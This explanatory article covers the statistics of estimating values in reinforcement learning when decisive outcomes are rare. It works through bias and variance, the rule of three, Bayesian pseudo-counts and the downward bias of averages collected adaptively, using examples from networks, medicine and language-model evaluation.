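# Estimating rewards and values when the outcomes that matter are rare

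## Rare outcomes, sparse rewards and scarce feedback

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number as a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. To do this it needs to estimate how good its present behaviour is, usually from past runs alone. A few runs are enough if they resemble one another, but not if one run in a thousand, or in a million, ends in something that outweighs the rest, such as a crash or the one correct solution to a hard problem. Engineers who simulate telephone networks and bridges have long had the same problem with overflowing buffers and structural failures.

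### Values, and the errors of estimates

An episode is one complete run of a task, from a starting state to an end: one car trip, one game, one answer from a chatbot. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and it usually involves chance, so $\pi(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the total reward collected in one episode,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

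where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, as in all the examples below, the return is a plain sum.

Two episodes under the same policy can have very different returns, because both the policy and the world involve chance. The value is the return $G$ averaged over that chance, $V = \mathbb{E}[G]$. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) writes the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$ as $V_\pi(s)$.

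An estimator is a recipe that turns observed episodes into a guess $\hat V$ at the value. The obvious one is the direct average of the observed returns, also called the Monte Carlo estimate:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i$$

A different batch of episodes would have produced a different guess, so judging an estimator means asking how its guesses would spread over many batches. Bias is the distance between the centre of that spread and the truth:

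$$\text{Bias} = \mathbb{E}[\hat V] - V$$

Variance is the width of the spread, whether or not its centre is in the right place:

$$\text{Var} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V - \mathbb{E}[\hat V])^2\big]$$

An estimator that ignores the data and always answers zero has no variance at all and, for most tasks, plenty of bias. The mean squared error counts both faults:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V - V)^2\big] = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}$$

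The split comes from writing $\hat V - V$ as $(\hat V - \mathbb{E}[\hat V]) + (\mathbb{E}[\hat V] - V)$ and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because the first bracket does. The split matters in practice because an estimator with a little bias can have a much smaller total error than an unbiased one with a huge variance.

Relative error is the standard deviation of an estimate divided by the size of the true value, $\sqrt{\text{Var}}/|V|$. It is the natural measure when the true value is tiny. Frank's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (2009), calculates it for the probability $z$ of a rare event. A single yes-or-no observation has relative error $\sqrt{z(1-z)}/z$, which is roughly $1/\sqrt{z}$ for small $z$, and averaging $n$ observations divides that by $\sqrt{n}$. As the event gets rarer, the absolute error shrinks but the relative error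 grows without limit.

### Three conditions that people confuse

Researchers often blame "sparse rewards" when a learning problem is hard, but they use the phrase for largely unrelated situations. Strictly, rewards are sparse when the reward function is zero at nearly every step. How rare an outcome is depends on both the policy and the environment. Feedback is scarce when a person judges few of the outcomes, however common those outcomes are.

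Suppose the only reward in a maze is 1, for stepping through the exit, and a policy finds the exit every time. If a run takes a hundred steps, ninety-nine of them give no reward, which is about as sparse as the reward could be. Yet every episode returns exactly 1, so the variance is zero and the direct average is correct after a single episode. A policy that wanders at random through the same maze, with a limit on the number of steps, may almost never get out. Reaching the exit is then a rare outcome, even though the reward function is the same.

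Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, made this point with a formal measure. They represent a task as a map of possible moves and define its reward density as the share of moves that give more than the base reward, which is normally zero. A task has sparse rewards if that share is above zero but far below 1. Their test map has 101 moves, three of which lead into the goal, for a density of about 0.030. They then blocked up to four unrewarded moves, raising the density to at most 3/97, about 0.031, and ran a random explorer on each version for 200,000 steps. The explorer reached the goal less often as the density rose. The change in density is tiny and they picked which moves to block, so the result is not evidence that denser rewards generally make a task harder, but it does show that density cannot be used to measure how often an outcome occurs.

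*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) offers a more practical comparison. It describes training a video-generating model on puzzles with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 for anything else. On mazes, which the model already solved 66.1% of the time, the success rate rose to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots without crossing the lines, it went from 2.4% to 2.5%. The two puzzles surely differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity, but the paper's explanation seems roughly right. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle, and if all of them fail, there is no difference to learn from.

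By contrast, a driving policy that crashes once in a million trips can have a dense reward, because its designers can reward it every second for steady progress. The log of ordinary trips can be enormous and still contain very little about crashes. A log of ten thousand trips has about a 99% chance of containing no crashes.

The chatbot whose users seldom rate its answers has a problem of scarce feedback, rather than rare outcomes or sparse rewards. Good answers may be common, and each answer has some quality whether or not anyone rates it. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study a formal model of this situation. The environment produces a reward at every step, and a separate process, the monitor, either passes the true reward on to the learner or withholds it. In their example, a human supervisor walks away. The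 learner stops receiving rewards, but the task is unchanged, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

So a withheld reward is different from a reward of zero, and mixing them up is costly. Suppose 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are good and worth 1, the others are worth 0, and users rate ten of them, nine favourably. The average over the rated answers is 0.9, which is correct. Anyone who fills in the blanks with zeros gets 0.009. (The average over rated answers is trustworthy only if users pick what to rate without regard to quality. Annoyed users who rate more often would drag it down.)

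Scarce feedback can also cause trouble when rewards are dense. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) describe a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The learner can observe a coin's value only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. They then add a penalty to every empty square that grows with distance from the large coin, so nearly every step gives the learner useful information it can observe. A learner that assumes the best about whatever it has not observed still walks to the near coin, observes nothing there, and has no reason to revise its assumption. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a simpler set-up, in which a fixed amount is deducted for each reward the learner chooses to observe, and the learner tries to maximise total reward minus total deductions.

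Scarce feedback can be the worst of the three in one respect. A rare outcome will eventually occur given enough episodes, but if the monitor never reveals a particular reward, the agent can't learn it from any amount of experience. In that case, Kazemipour and colleagues settle for the policy that would be best if every such reward were as bad as possible.

All three conditions can hold at once, and software repair comes close to a real example. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter language model on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public code repositories. Each attempt takes about ten turns of shell commands, and the final reward doesn't show which turns mattered. Success was also rare. When the run stopped at training step 146, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Feedback was not scarce,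 though, because automatic tests graded the attempts. All three conditions would hold if the project had no tests, the model fixed the bug in one attempt out of 100, and a maintainer had time to read only one patch in 50, picked at random. In 10,000 attempts, the maintainer would read 200 patches and see about two of the roughly 100 fixes. Rewarding useful intermediate commands would make the rewards less sparse, but it would not increase the number of patches the maintainer could read.

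### When a rare event counts

In the simulation literature, Frank notes, "rare" refers only to probability, typically one in a thousand or less. That definition is too broad for estimating a value, because many unlikely events don't affect it. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008), the conference paper behind the thesis, therefore includes an event's consequences in its definition.

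They split the world's behaviour in two. In state $s$, with a small probability $\varepsilon(s)$, something unusual happens and the next state $s'$ comes from a distribution $g$ that takes no account of the system's action. Otherwise the next state comes from the normal dynamics $f$, which do depend on the action:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon(s))\,f(s' \mid s,a) + \varepsilon(s)\,g(s' \mid s)$$

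For a given policy, a set of states counts as a rare event set on three conditions:

1. The normal dynamics never lead into it.
2. The unusual dynamics can.
3. For at least one state $s$, $|V_f(s) - V(s)| \gg 0$, where $V_f$ is the value computed as if the normal dynamics were all there was.

The third condition does most of the work. In words, ignoring the event has to change the value substantially.

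Frank and colleagues' test case, a telecommunications network linking ten cities, shows what their definition excludes. Each link fails with probability 1/1,460 a day, or about once in four years, and stays down for around twelve hours. If the network is a tree, with nine links and a single route between any two cities, any failure cuts some cities off and the undelivered traffic incurs a heavy penalty. Link failures in this network count as rare events. If the network has enough spare links for traffic to take another route, each link fails just as often, but a failure has almost no effect. $V_f$ and $V$ then nearly coincide, so the failure no longer meets their definition of a rare event.

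For episodes that end in one of two ways the third condition reduces to simple arithmetic. If the unusual ending has probability $p$, then

$$V_f - V = p\,(G_{\text{normal}} - G_{\text{rare}})$$

An ending that has probability 0.001 and returns 0.9 instead of the normal 1 shifts the value by 0.0001, and an estimator can safely miss it. A one-in-a-million crash shifts the value of a trip by as much as an ordinary trip earns only if the loss from the crash is about as large as the earnings from a million ordinary trips. A loss that large does not seem far-fetched for a fatal accident.

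The definition has two weaknesses. "Much greater than zero" has no scale, so multiplying every reward by a thousand can make a negligible event appear serious. It would be more useful to compare the shift in value with the gap between the options under consideration, since a shift smaller than that gap cannot change which option is best. The condition also applies to the rare states collectively, so opposite effects can cancel. For example, a gain of 1,000 in one episode out of 2,000 and an equally likely loss of 1,000 leave the value unchanged but make every estimate of it extremely noisy.

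The first condition is too narrow for most applications because it excludes outcomes caused by the agent's own actions. It covers a gust of wind that rolls a robot over, but not a robot steering itself off a ledge. Frank and colleagues use this restriction because their algorithm relies on a simulator that can raise or lower the rate of outside events such as gusts. But a coding model's rare successes result from its own actions, as do many of a driving policy's crashes. In the wider sense, a rare outcome is one that few episodes reach but that substantially changes the value, whatever causes it.

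### A risky option and a safe one

A small example isolates the difficulty. At the start of each episode a system chooses between two options. The safe option always returns 0.5. The risky option returns 1 in 999 episodes out of 1,000, on average, and loses 1,000 in the other. Its true value is

$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-1{,}000) = -0.001$$

so the safe option is better by 0.501 per episode. Leave the loss out of the calculation and the risky option is worth 1, twice as much as the safe one. The shift of 1.001 is about double the true gap between the options, and it reverses the choice, so the loss easily passes the third condition. It fits the first as well, if choosing the risky option leads to a state in which chance alone decides whether the loss strikes.

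Relative error is a poor measure here because the true value is so close to zero that even an excellent estimate would have a large relative error. A better test is whether the estimate falls on the correct side of 0.5.

Each episode lasts one step and gives a nonzero reward, and the system observes every return, so neither sparse rewards nor scarce feedback is a problem here. But the loss is rare. If the risky option is tried 100 times, there is about a 90% chance that every return is 1.

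## The plain average when a rare outcome decides the value

A learner that averages 100 such returns will conclude that the risky option is worth 1 and choose it over the safe one. Yet the direct average is an unbiased estimator, and the proof takes one line. Suppose an experimenter settles on $n$ episodes in advance and runs them all under the same policy. Each return then has expected value $V$, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

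$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[G_i] = V$$

The proof holds however rare the outcome is, and the episodes don't have to be independent. But it fails if early results influence what the experimenter tries next or when the experiment stops.

Independence matters for the variance. If the returns are independent, the cross terms average to zero and the variances add:

$$\text{Var}[\hat V] = \frac{\text{Var}[G]}{n}$$

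### How many episodes a rare outcome takes

Let $X_i$ be 1 if episode $i$ ends in the rare outcome, which has probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. The direct average of the $X_i$ is $\hat p$, the share of episodes that ended that way. Since $X_i^2 = X_i$, a single observation has variance $\mathbb{E}[X_i^2] - p^2 = p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent ones has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The relative error is therefore

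$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

A relative error of 10% requires $n = 100(1-p)/p$ episodes, or about $100/p$ for small $p$. That is roughly 100,000 episodes for a one-in-a-thousand outcome and 100 million for a one-in-a-million outcome. The relative error is then about $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of rare outcomes in the data. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 expected rare outcomes and an error of 50% requires about four, however many ordinary episodes the data contains. Relative error here means one standard deviation, so even with 100 expected rare outcomes, the estimate will be off by more than 10% in roughly a third of data sets.

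*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) describes the same scaling for values in general. When a value is tiny because only improbable paths earn any reward, the direct average often needs a number of episodes proportional to one over the value. The paper also points out that the direct average can use only completed episodes, which can be extremely long.

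For an episode with two possible endings, the error in the value is just the error in $\hat p$ multiplied by the difference between the two returns. In the risky option that difference is 1,001, so the standard deviation of the average is

$$1{,}001\sqrt{\frac{0.001 \times 0.999}{n}} \approx \frac{31.6}{\sqrt{n}}$$

After 1,000 episodes this is about 1.0, or twice the true gap of 0.501 between the options.

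### Why unbiased does not mean close

The number of rare outcomes in $n$ independent episodes follows the binomial distribution. When $p$ is small, a simpler formula does almost as well. In *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events* (2023), Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja use it to rank advertisements whose sales are rare but lucrative. It is the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly $k$ rare outcomes is

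$$P(K = k) \approx e^{-np}\,\frac{(np)^k}{k!}$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the expected number of rare outcomes is 1. About 37% of data sets ($e^{-1}$) contain no rare outcomes and give an estimate of zero. Another 37% or so contain exactly one and give the correct probability. The remaining 26% contain two or more and give an estimate at least double the true value. These last data sets contain 2.4 rare outcomes on average, and unbiasedness guarantees only that their overestimates balance the zeros from the first group.

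With 100 episodes, about 90% of experimenters get an estimate of zero. The smallest estimate anyone else can get is 1 in 100, which is ten times the true value. Every possible estimate is therefore wrong by at least 100%, although the mean of all the estimates is exactly right.

The errors are both large and lopsided. When the rare outcome is a loss, most small data sets make the option look better than it is, and a few make it look much worse. With one loss in 100 episodes, for example, the risky option averages −9.01. The pattern reverses when the rare outcome is a success, so most learners would reject an option worth having. Unbiasedness is little help to an experimenter with only one data set, because the errors cancel only when averaged over many possible data sets.

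### Ranking the risky option against the safe one

Putting the two options in the right order is easier than estimating the value well, but the chance of success behaves oddly. If $k$ of the $n$ risky episodes end in the loss, the average return is

$$\hat V = \frac{(n-k) - 1{,}000k}{n} = 1 - \frac{1{,}001k}{n}$$

The learner ranks the risky option first if this is above 0.5, which means $n > 2{,}002k$. That is true for any number of episodes if there have been no losses, but only from the 2,003rd episode if there has been one.

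| Episodes of the risky option | Losses that still leave it ranked first | Chance of that wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | none | 36.8% |
| 2,000 | none | 13.5% |
| 2,003 | none or one | 40.5% |
| 4,000 | none or one | 9.1% |
| 4,005 | up to two | 23.7% |

Three more episodes, from 2,000 to 2,003, triple the chance of a mistake. At 2,000 episodes, a learner that has seen one loss has an average of $(1{,}999 - 1{,}000)/2{,}000 = 0.4995$ and correctly prefers the safe option. Three ordinary episodes later the average is $1{,}002/2{,}003$, or about 0.5002, and the learner changes its mind. About 27% of learners have seen exactly one loss at this point, and nearly all of them cross the line together. (At exactly 2,002 episodes, one loss produces a tie.)

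The standard deviation of the average falls slightly between 2,000 and 2,003 episodes, as the formula requires, so by the usual measure the extra data have not made the estimate worse. But the average can take only a few widely separated values, and each drifts upwards as ordinary episodes accumulate. When one of these values passes 0.5, all the learners whose average has that value switch to the wrong answer together. The resulting jumps in the chance of a wrong ranking shrink with time, and that chance stays below 5% from about 10,500 episodes on. This is roughly a tenth of the episodes needed to estimate $p$ with a 10% relative error, because getting the order right only requires knowing $p$ to within about a factor of two.

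In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues found the same unevenness in a different test. They checked how often plain random testing estimates the failure probability $p$ to within a factor of three, and noted that running more episodes does not steadily improve the result when the number of episodes is near $1/p$. The arithmetic above explains why. With slightly fewer than $3/p$ episodes, a single failure gives an estimate just above $p/3$, which is within the allowed range. With slightly more, a single failure gives an estimate just below $p/3$, so the chance of a miss jumps from about 5% to about 20%.

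Their experiments also show how ranking goes wrong in a real comparison. They took 50 versions of a controller for a simulated humanoid, saved at different stages of its training, and tried to find the one least likely to fall over. After random testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen. Those versions did not all have the same failure rate, but the direct average gave every one of them the same estimate of zero, and the only way to choose among them was to pick at random. (In an appendix, Uesato and colleagues put the chance of seeing no failure in $2/p$ episodes above 50%. That must be a slip, because the limit they use to get there gives $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, the same as for the risky option at 2,000 episodes.)

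### A standard error of zero

An experimenter would normally hope for a warning from the error bar. The usual standard error replaces the unknown variance of the returns with the variance in the sample:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(G_i - \hat V)^2$$

If no rare outcome has occurred, every return equals the average, so every term in the sum is zero and the standard error is too. After 100 episodes without the rare loss, the estimate for the risky option is 1 ± 0. The estimate for the safe option is 0.5 ± 0, which is correct because its return is constant. The two estimates look equally certain, even though the risky option can lose 1,000.

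The error bar is therefore narrowest when the most important outcome is missing from the data. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data, doesn't help, because resampling a list of a hundred ones produces only ones.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied the problem in language model tests, many of which have only tens or hundreds of questions. The usual error bar relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. On a benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, some of the standard intervals had zero width. They also simulated tests of 100 questions, drawing the true success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, and found that intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

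That shortfall looks modest because few of the simulated success rates were close to 0 or 1. It is much larger for an outcome with probability 0.001 and 1,000 episodes. In 37% of data sets, the rare outcome never occurs and the interval is the single point zero, which excludes the true value. Nearly all the other intervals contain the true value, so the nominal 95% interval contains it about 63% of the time.

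Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927. Wilson's method calculates the spread from each candidate value of $p$ instead of from the estimate, and keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors of the observed share. When the observed share is zero, the largest surviving candidate satisfies

$$p = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

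For 1,000 clean episodes the interval runs from 0 to about 0.0038, which does include the truth.

### The rule of three

Statisticians call this situation, in which an event is possible but has not yet occurred in the data, a zero-numerator problem. There is a shortcut for it that needs no software. If the event has probability $p$, a run of $n$ clean episodes has probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

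$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the rare outcome never occurs in n episodes, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, so 1,000 clean episodes give a limit of about 0.003. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when a colleague reports an operation with no complications, and gave it for series of more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives a limit of 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. The limit assumes that the episodes are independent and run under the conditions that matter, so 1,000 clean trips in dry weather put no limit on the probability of a crash in snow.

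The limit is easy to misread as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 out of 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167 patients, so the rule of three puts its risk at no more than 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old dye. This doesn't show that the new dye is worse, because the old dye would also cause no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time. The new dye's record therefore hardly distinguishes the two.

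A related mistake is comparing one option's upper limit with another option's average, which *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies as a source of incoherent decisions. Adding upper limits together also overstates the limit on the total. Suppose a system could fail in ten ways, and none of these failures occurs in 1,000 episodes. The upper limit for each is 0.3%, so the ten limits sum to 3%. But because no episode contained a failure, the upper limit on the total is also 0.3%.

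A high estimate is not always the cautious one, either. The newborn daughter of one of the dye paper's authors was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. If that limit were the actual rate, her result would probably be a false alarm, and her chance of having the disorder would be less than 2%. The plain average puts the false-positive rate at zero, which would make the diagnosis certain.

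Rates well below the limit are even harder to tell apart. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from a security vendor's research lab, compares how probable a clean safety test is under two failure rates. The test uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A clean result is 77% as probable at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it is barely evidence for the lower rate. The same test is informative about more common failures. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of a clean result falls below 5% after 299 prompts, in line with the rule of three.

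### What a clean record leaves out about the size of the loss

The rule of three is about probability, and a value also depends on how bad the outcome is. A clean record contains no example of the loss, so it has nothing to offer on that. Suppose an ordinary episode of some option returns 1, and 1,000 episodes have gone by without a loss. With $L$ for the size of the possible loss, the rule gives a lower limit on the value:

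$$V \ge 1 - \frac{3}{n}(1 + L)$$

With the same data, the limit is about 0.97 for a loss of 10, −2 for a loss of 1,000 and −299 for a loss of 100,000. If the loss is known to be 1,000, this rule requires about 6,000 clean episodes to show that the option beats a safe return of 0.5. If the loss has no known upper bound, no number of clean episodes is enough.

Methods that guarantee a correct ranking therefore need an upper limit on rewards that comes from something other than the observed data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues assume that the advertiser knows the largest reward each advertisement could bring. Their calculation includes that reward as a possible outcome even if no customer has ever produced it, which allows for an advertisement being better than its record.

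Knowing only the ceiling is expensive, though. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that Uesato and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, requires nothing except the range $a$ of the possible returns. To keep the chance of overestimating the value by $\epsilon$ or more below $\delta$, it asks for

$$n \ge \frac{a^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For the risky option, with a range of 1,001, a margin of 0.501 and a 5% chance of error, the bound gives about 6 million episodes, though about 10,500 are enough. The bound is larger because it must hold for every option with the same range, including one that loses 1,000 in half of its episodes and so has a far larger variance. An experimenter who knew that losses were rare could use far fewer episodes, but a record without losses isn't strong enough evidence of that by itself.

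### Adding imaginary episodes

The direct average treats a clean record as if nothing else were known. Usually something is. An engineer who has worked with similar systems may think that failures happen about once in a thousand runs, and can put that belief into the estimate as pseudo-counts, which are imaginary episodes added to the real ones. With $a$ imaginary rare outcomes and $b$ imaginary ordinary ones, and $K$ rare outcomes in $n$ real episodes, the estimate is

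$$\tilde p = \frac{a + K}{a + b + n}$$

In Bayesian terms, a Beta$(a,b)$ distribution describes the engineer's uncertainty about $p$ before seeing any data, and $\tilde p$ is the mean of the updated distribution after seeing the data. People usually call $\tilde p$ the Beta-Bernoulli estimate, where a Bernoulli trial is one that either produces the outcome or doesn't. When $a = b = 0$, $\tilde p$ equals the direct average.

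Let $\mu = a/(a+b)$ be the prior guess and $w = (a+b)/(a+b+n)$ the imaginary episodes' share of the total. The estimate is then a weighted average of the guess and the data, $\tilde p = w\mu + (1-w)\hat p$. Since $\hat p$ is unbiased and has variance $p(1-p)/n$,

$$\text{Bias} = w(\mu - p), \qquad \text{Var} = (1-w)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

*Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same tradeoff between bias and variance for language-model training. Pseudo-counts always reduce the variance, but whether they reduce the total error depends on the guess they encode.

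Beta(1, 999) is equivalent to one rare outcome in 1,000 imaginary episodes. Its mean is exactly right when $p$ is 0.001, so this is the most favorable case for it. Beta(1, 1) treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. People often choose it because it seems neutral, but its mean is 0.5, which is 500 times too high here. With 1,000 real episodes, the three estimates compare as follows.

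| Estimate of $p = 0.001$ | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct average | 0 | $9.99 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.99 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Beta(1, 999), the good prior | 0 | $2.50 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.50 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Beta(1, 1), the bad prior | $9.96 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9.95 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.99 \times 10^{-6}$ |

With 1,000 real episodes, the good prior's mean squared error is a quarter of the direct average's, and the bad prior's is double the direct average's. The bad prior does this much damage with only two imaginary episodes because one of them is a rare outcome, and the real data contain only about one. With 100 real episodes, the good prior cuts the direct average's error to less than a hundredth, while the bad prior increases it more than tenfold.

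The Beta-Bernoulli estimate can beat the direct average even when the guess is wrong. With 1,000 imaginary and 1,000 real episodes, $w$ is one half, and the estimate is better as long as the guess is within about 0.0017 of the truth. A guess of 0.0025, two and a half times the true value, would still give a better estimate than the direct average.

You can't tell from a clean record whether the guess was any good. Winkler and colleagues found that in zero-numerator problems, even the priors that statisticians use to express ignorance give very different estimates. For the new dye, with no reactions in 167 patients, Beta(1, 1) gives an estimated risk of 0.59%, Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 0.30%, and Beta(0, 0) gives zero. Winkler and colleagues argue for basing the prior on what people actually know. For the newborn's test, they consulted medical experts and settled on Beta(1, 999). After 13,000 correct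 negatives, this gave a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and about a 5% chance that she had the disorder.

A better estimate of $p$ does not always give a better ranking. Suppose the learner knows that the risky option's loss is 1,000 and values the option at $1 - 1{,}001\tilde p$. After 100 episodes, both priors always rank the safe option first, while the direct average gets the order wrong 90% of the time. After 1,500 episodes without a loss, the good prior's estimate has dropped to 1 in 2,500, low enough to rank the risky option first. About 22% of learners will have seen no loss by then, and all of them will choose wrongly if they use the good prior. The bad prior still ranks the options correctly in every case, because it overestimates $p$ and so favours the safe option, which is the better one here. It would also rank an option that always returns 1 below the safe 0.5 until the record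 reached 2,000 episodes without a loss.

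## How averages become biased when past results steer what is tried next

The proof that the direct average is unbiased assumed that the number of episodes was fixed in advance. But a reward-seeking learner usually chooses an option more often when it has given high returns, so the number of episodes $N$ for each option depends on that option's past returns. The average is then a sum divided by a random number, and its expectation does not generally equal the expected sum divided by the expected number of episodes.

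Part of the proof survives. Let $S$ be the sum of an option's returns. As long as $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is finite, $\mathbb{E}[S] = V\,\mathbb{E}[N]$, even if the learner decides after every episode whether to go on, because the decision to try again has no influence on what the next try returns. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, use this to get an exact formula for the bias. (A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options whose returns are unknown.) Since $S = \hat V N$,

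$$\text{Cov}(\hat V, N) = \mathbb{E}[\hat V N] - \mathbb{E}[\hat V]\,\mathbb{E}[N] = (V - \mathbb{E}[\hat V])\,\mathbb{E}[N]$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] - V = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat V, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

If $N$ is fixed, the covariance and the bias are both zero. If high averages tend to occur with many episodes, the covariance is positive and the average is too low in expectation.

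### Lucky averages get corrected and unlucky ones don't

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that common learning rules produce this downward bias. In their set-up, a learner picks one of several options in each of $T$ rounds, with $T$ fixed beforehand. The theorem puts two conditions on the rule for picking:

- **Exploit.** Take two possible histories of an option, equal in length, with everything else the same. If the rule picks the option after the history with the lower average, it also picks it after the one with the higher average.
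- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When the rule passes over an option, that option's returns have no effect on which of the others it picks.

Under these conditions, $\mathbb{E}[\hat V_k] \le V_k$ for every option $k$, including the best one. Equality holds only if the number of times the learner tries an option doesn't depend on that option's own returns. The returns can have any distribution with a finite mean. If there are only two options, the Exploit condition alone is enough. Both conditions hold for the greedy rule, which always picks the option with the highest average so far, and for ε-greedy, which does the same but picks a random option a fraction ε of the time. They also hold for lil'UCB, which adds a bonus to the averages of options with few tries.

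The proof follows a single option and holds fixed what the other options would return. If the option's early returns are above its true value, the learner tries it more often, and the new returns pull the average back down. If they are below, the learner tries it less often, so the average stays low.

The smallest example fits in three rounds. Two options each pay 1 or 0, with probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ of paying 1. The learner tries each once and gives the third try to whichever did better, with ties going to option 1. Option 1 misses its second try only if it paid 0 and option 2 paid 1, which has probability $(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$. Its average then stays at 0, when another try would have raised it to $\mu_1/2$ in expectation. The bias is therefore

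$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$$

If both probabilities are one half, the estimates for option 1 average 0.4375 instead of 0.5.

The bias also arises when the learner keeps sampling an option but samples it less after poor results. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who observes two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then takes ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. On average, an early average of 1 shrinks to 1/6, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across all learners, the expected final average is −0.141, below the true mean of 0. Sampling more after bad results reverses the bias, so a tester who runs extra episodes whenever a system looks poor will overrate it on average.

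### Missing a rare gain and meeting a rare loss

Rare outcomes make these biases very large. Suppose a jackpot option returns 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and nothing otherwise, so its true value is 1. The alternative always returns 0.5. A learner tries the jackpot option ten times and stays with it only if the average is above 0.5. About 99% of learners ($0.999^{10}$) see no win, switch to the alternative permanently, and keep an estimate of 0 for an option worth twice as much.

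If all the learners stopped at ten episodes, the high averages of the 1% who win would exactly balance the zeros of the rest. But the winners carry on. A single win keeps a learner's average above 0.5 until episode 2,000, which is enough to justify continuing, so suppose the winners go on to 1,000 episodes. Their averages fall to about 2 in expectation, while everyone else's estimate stays at zero, so the mean over all learners drops from 1 to about 0.02. The extra episodes usually improve the winners' own estimates but leave the mean estimate fifty times too low.

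Now take the risky option from earlier, with its usual return of 1 and its one-in-a-thousand loss of 1,000. A learner stays with it until the first loss and then switches permanently to the safe 0.5. If the loss comes in episode $N$, the frozen average is

$$\hat V = \frac{(N-1) - 1{,}000}{N} = 1 - \frac{1{,}001}{N}$$

A loss in episode 100 leaves an estimate of −9.01. To average over all possible values of $N$, use the fact that the waiting time for an event of probability $p$ satisfies

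$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

which is about 0.0069 here, so the frozen averages have a mean of about −5.9.

Both biases are downward, but the jackpot learner leaves a good option too soon, whereas the other learner leaves a bad option too late. Every learner of the second kind eventually runs into the loss, after 1,000 episodes on average, and by then has earned about 500 less than it would have earned from the safe option. The exaggerated estimate does no further harm, because leaving was right.

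Most learners can overestimate an option even when the average estimate is biased downward. After 100 episodes of the risky option, the roughly 90% of learners who haven't had a loss still overrate it. The mean of all the estimates is about −4.1 because a few learners had the loss early and their estimates stayed at values such as −99.

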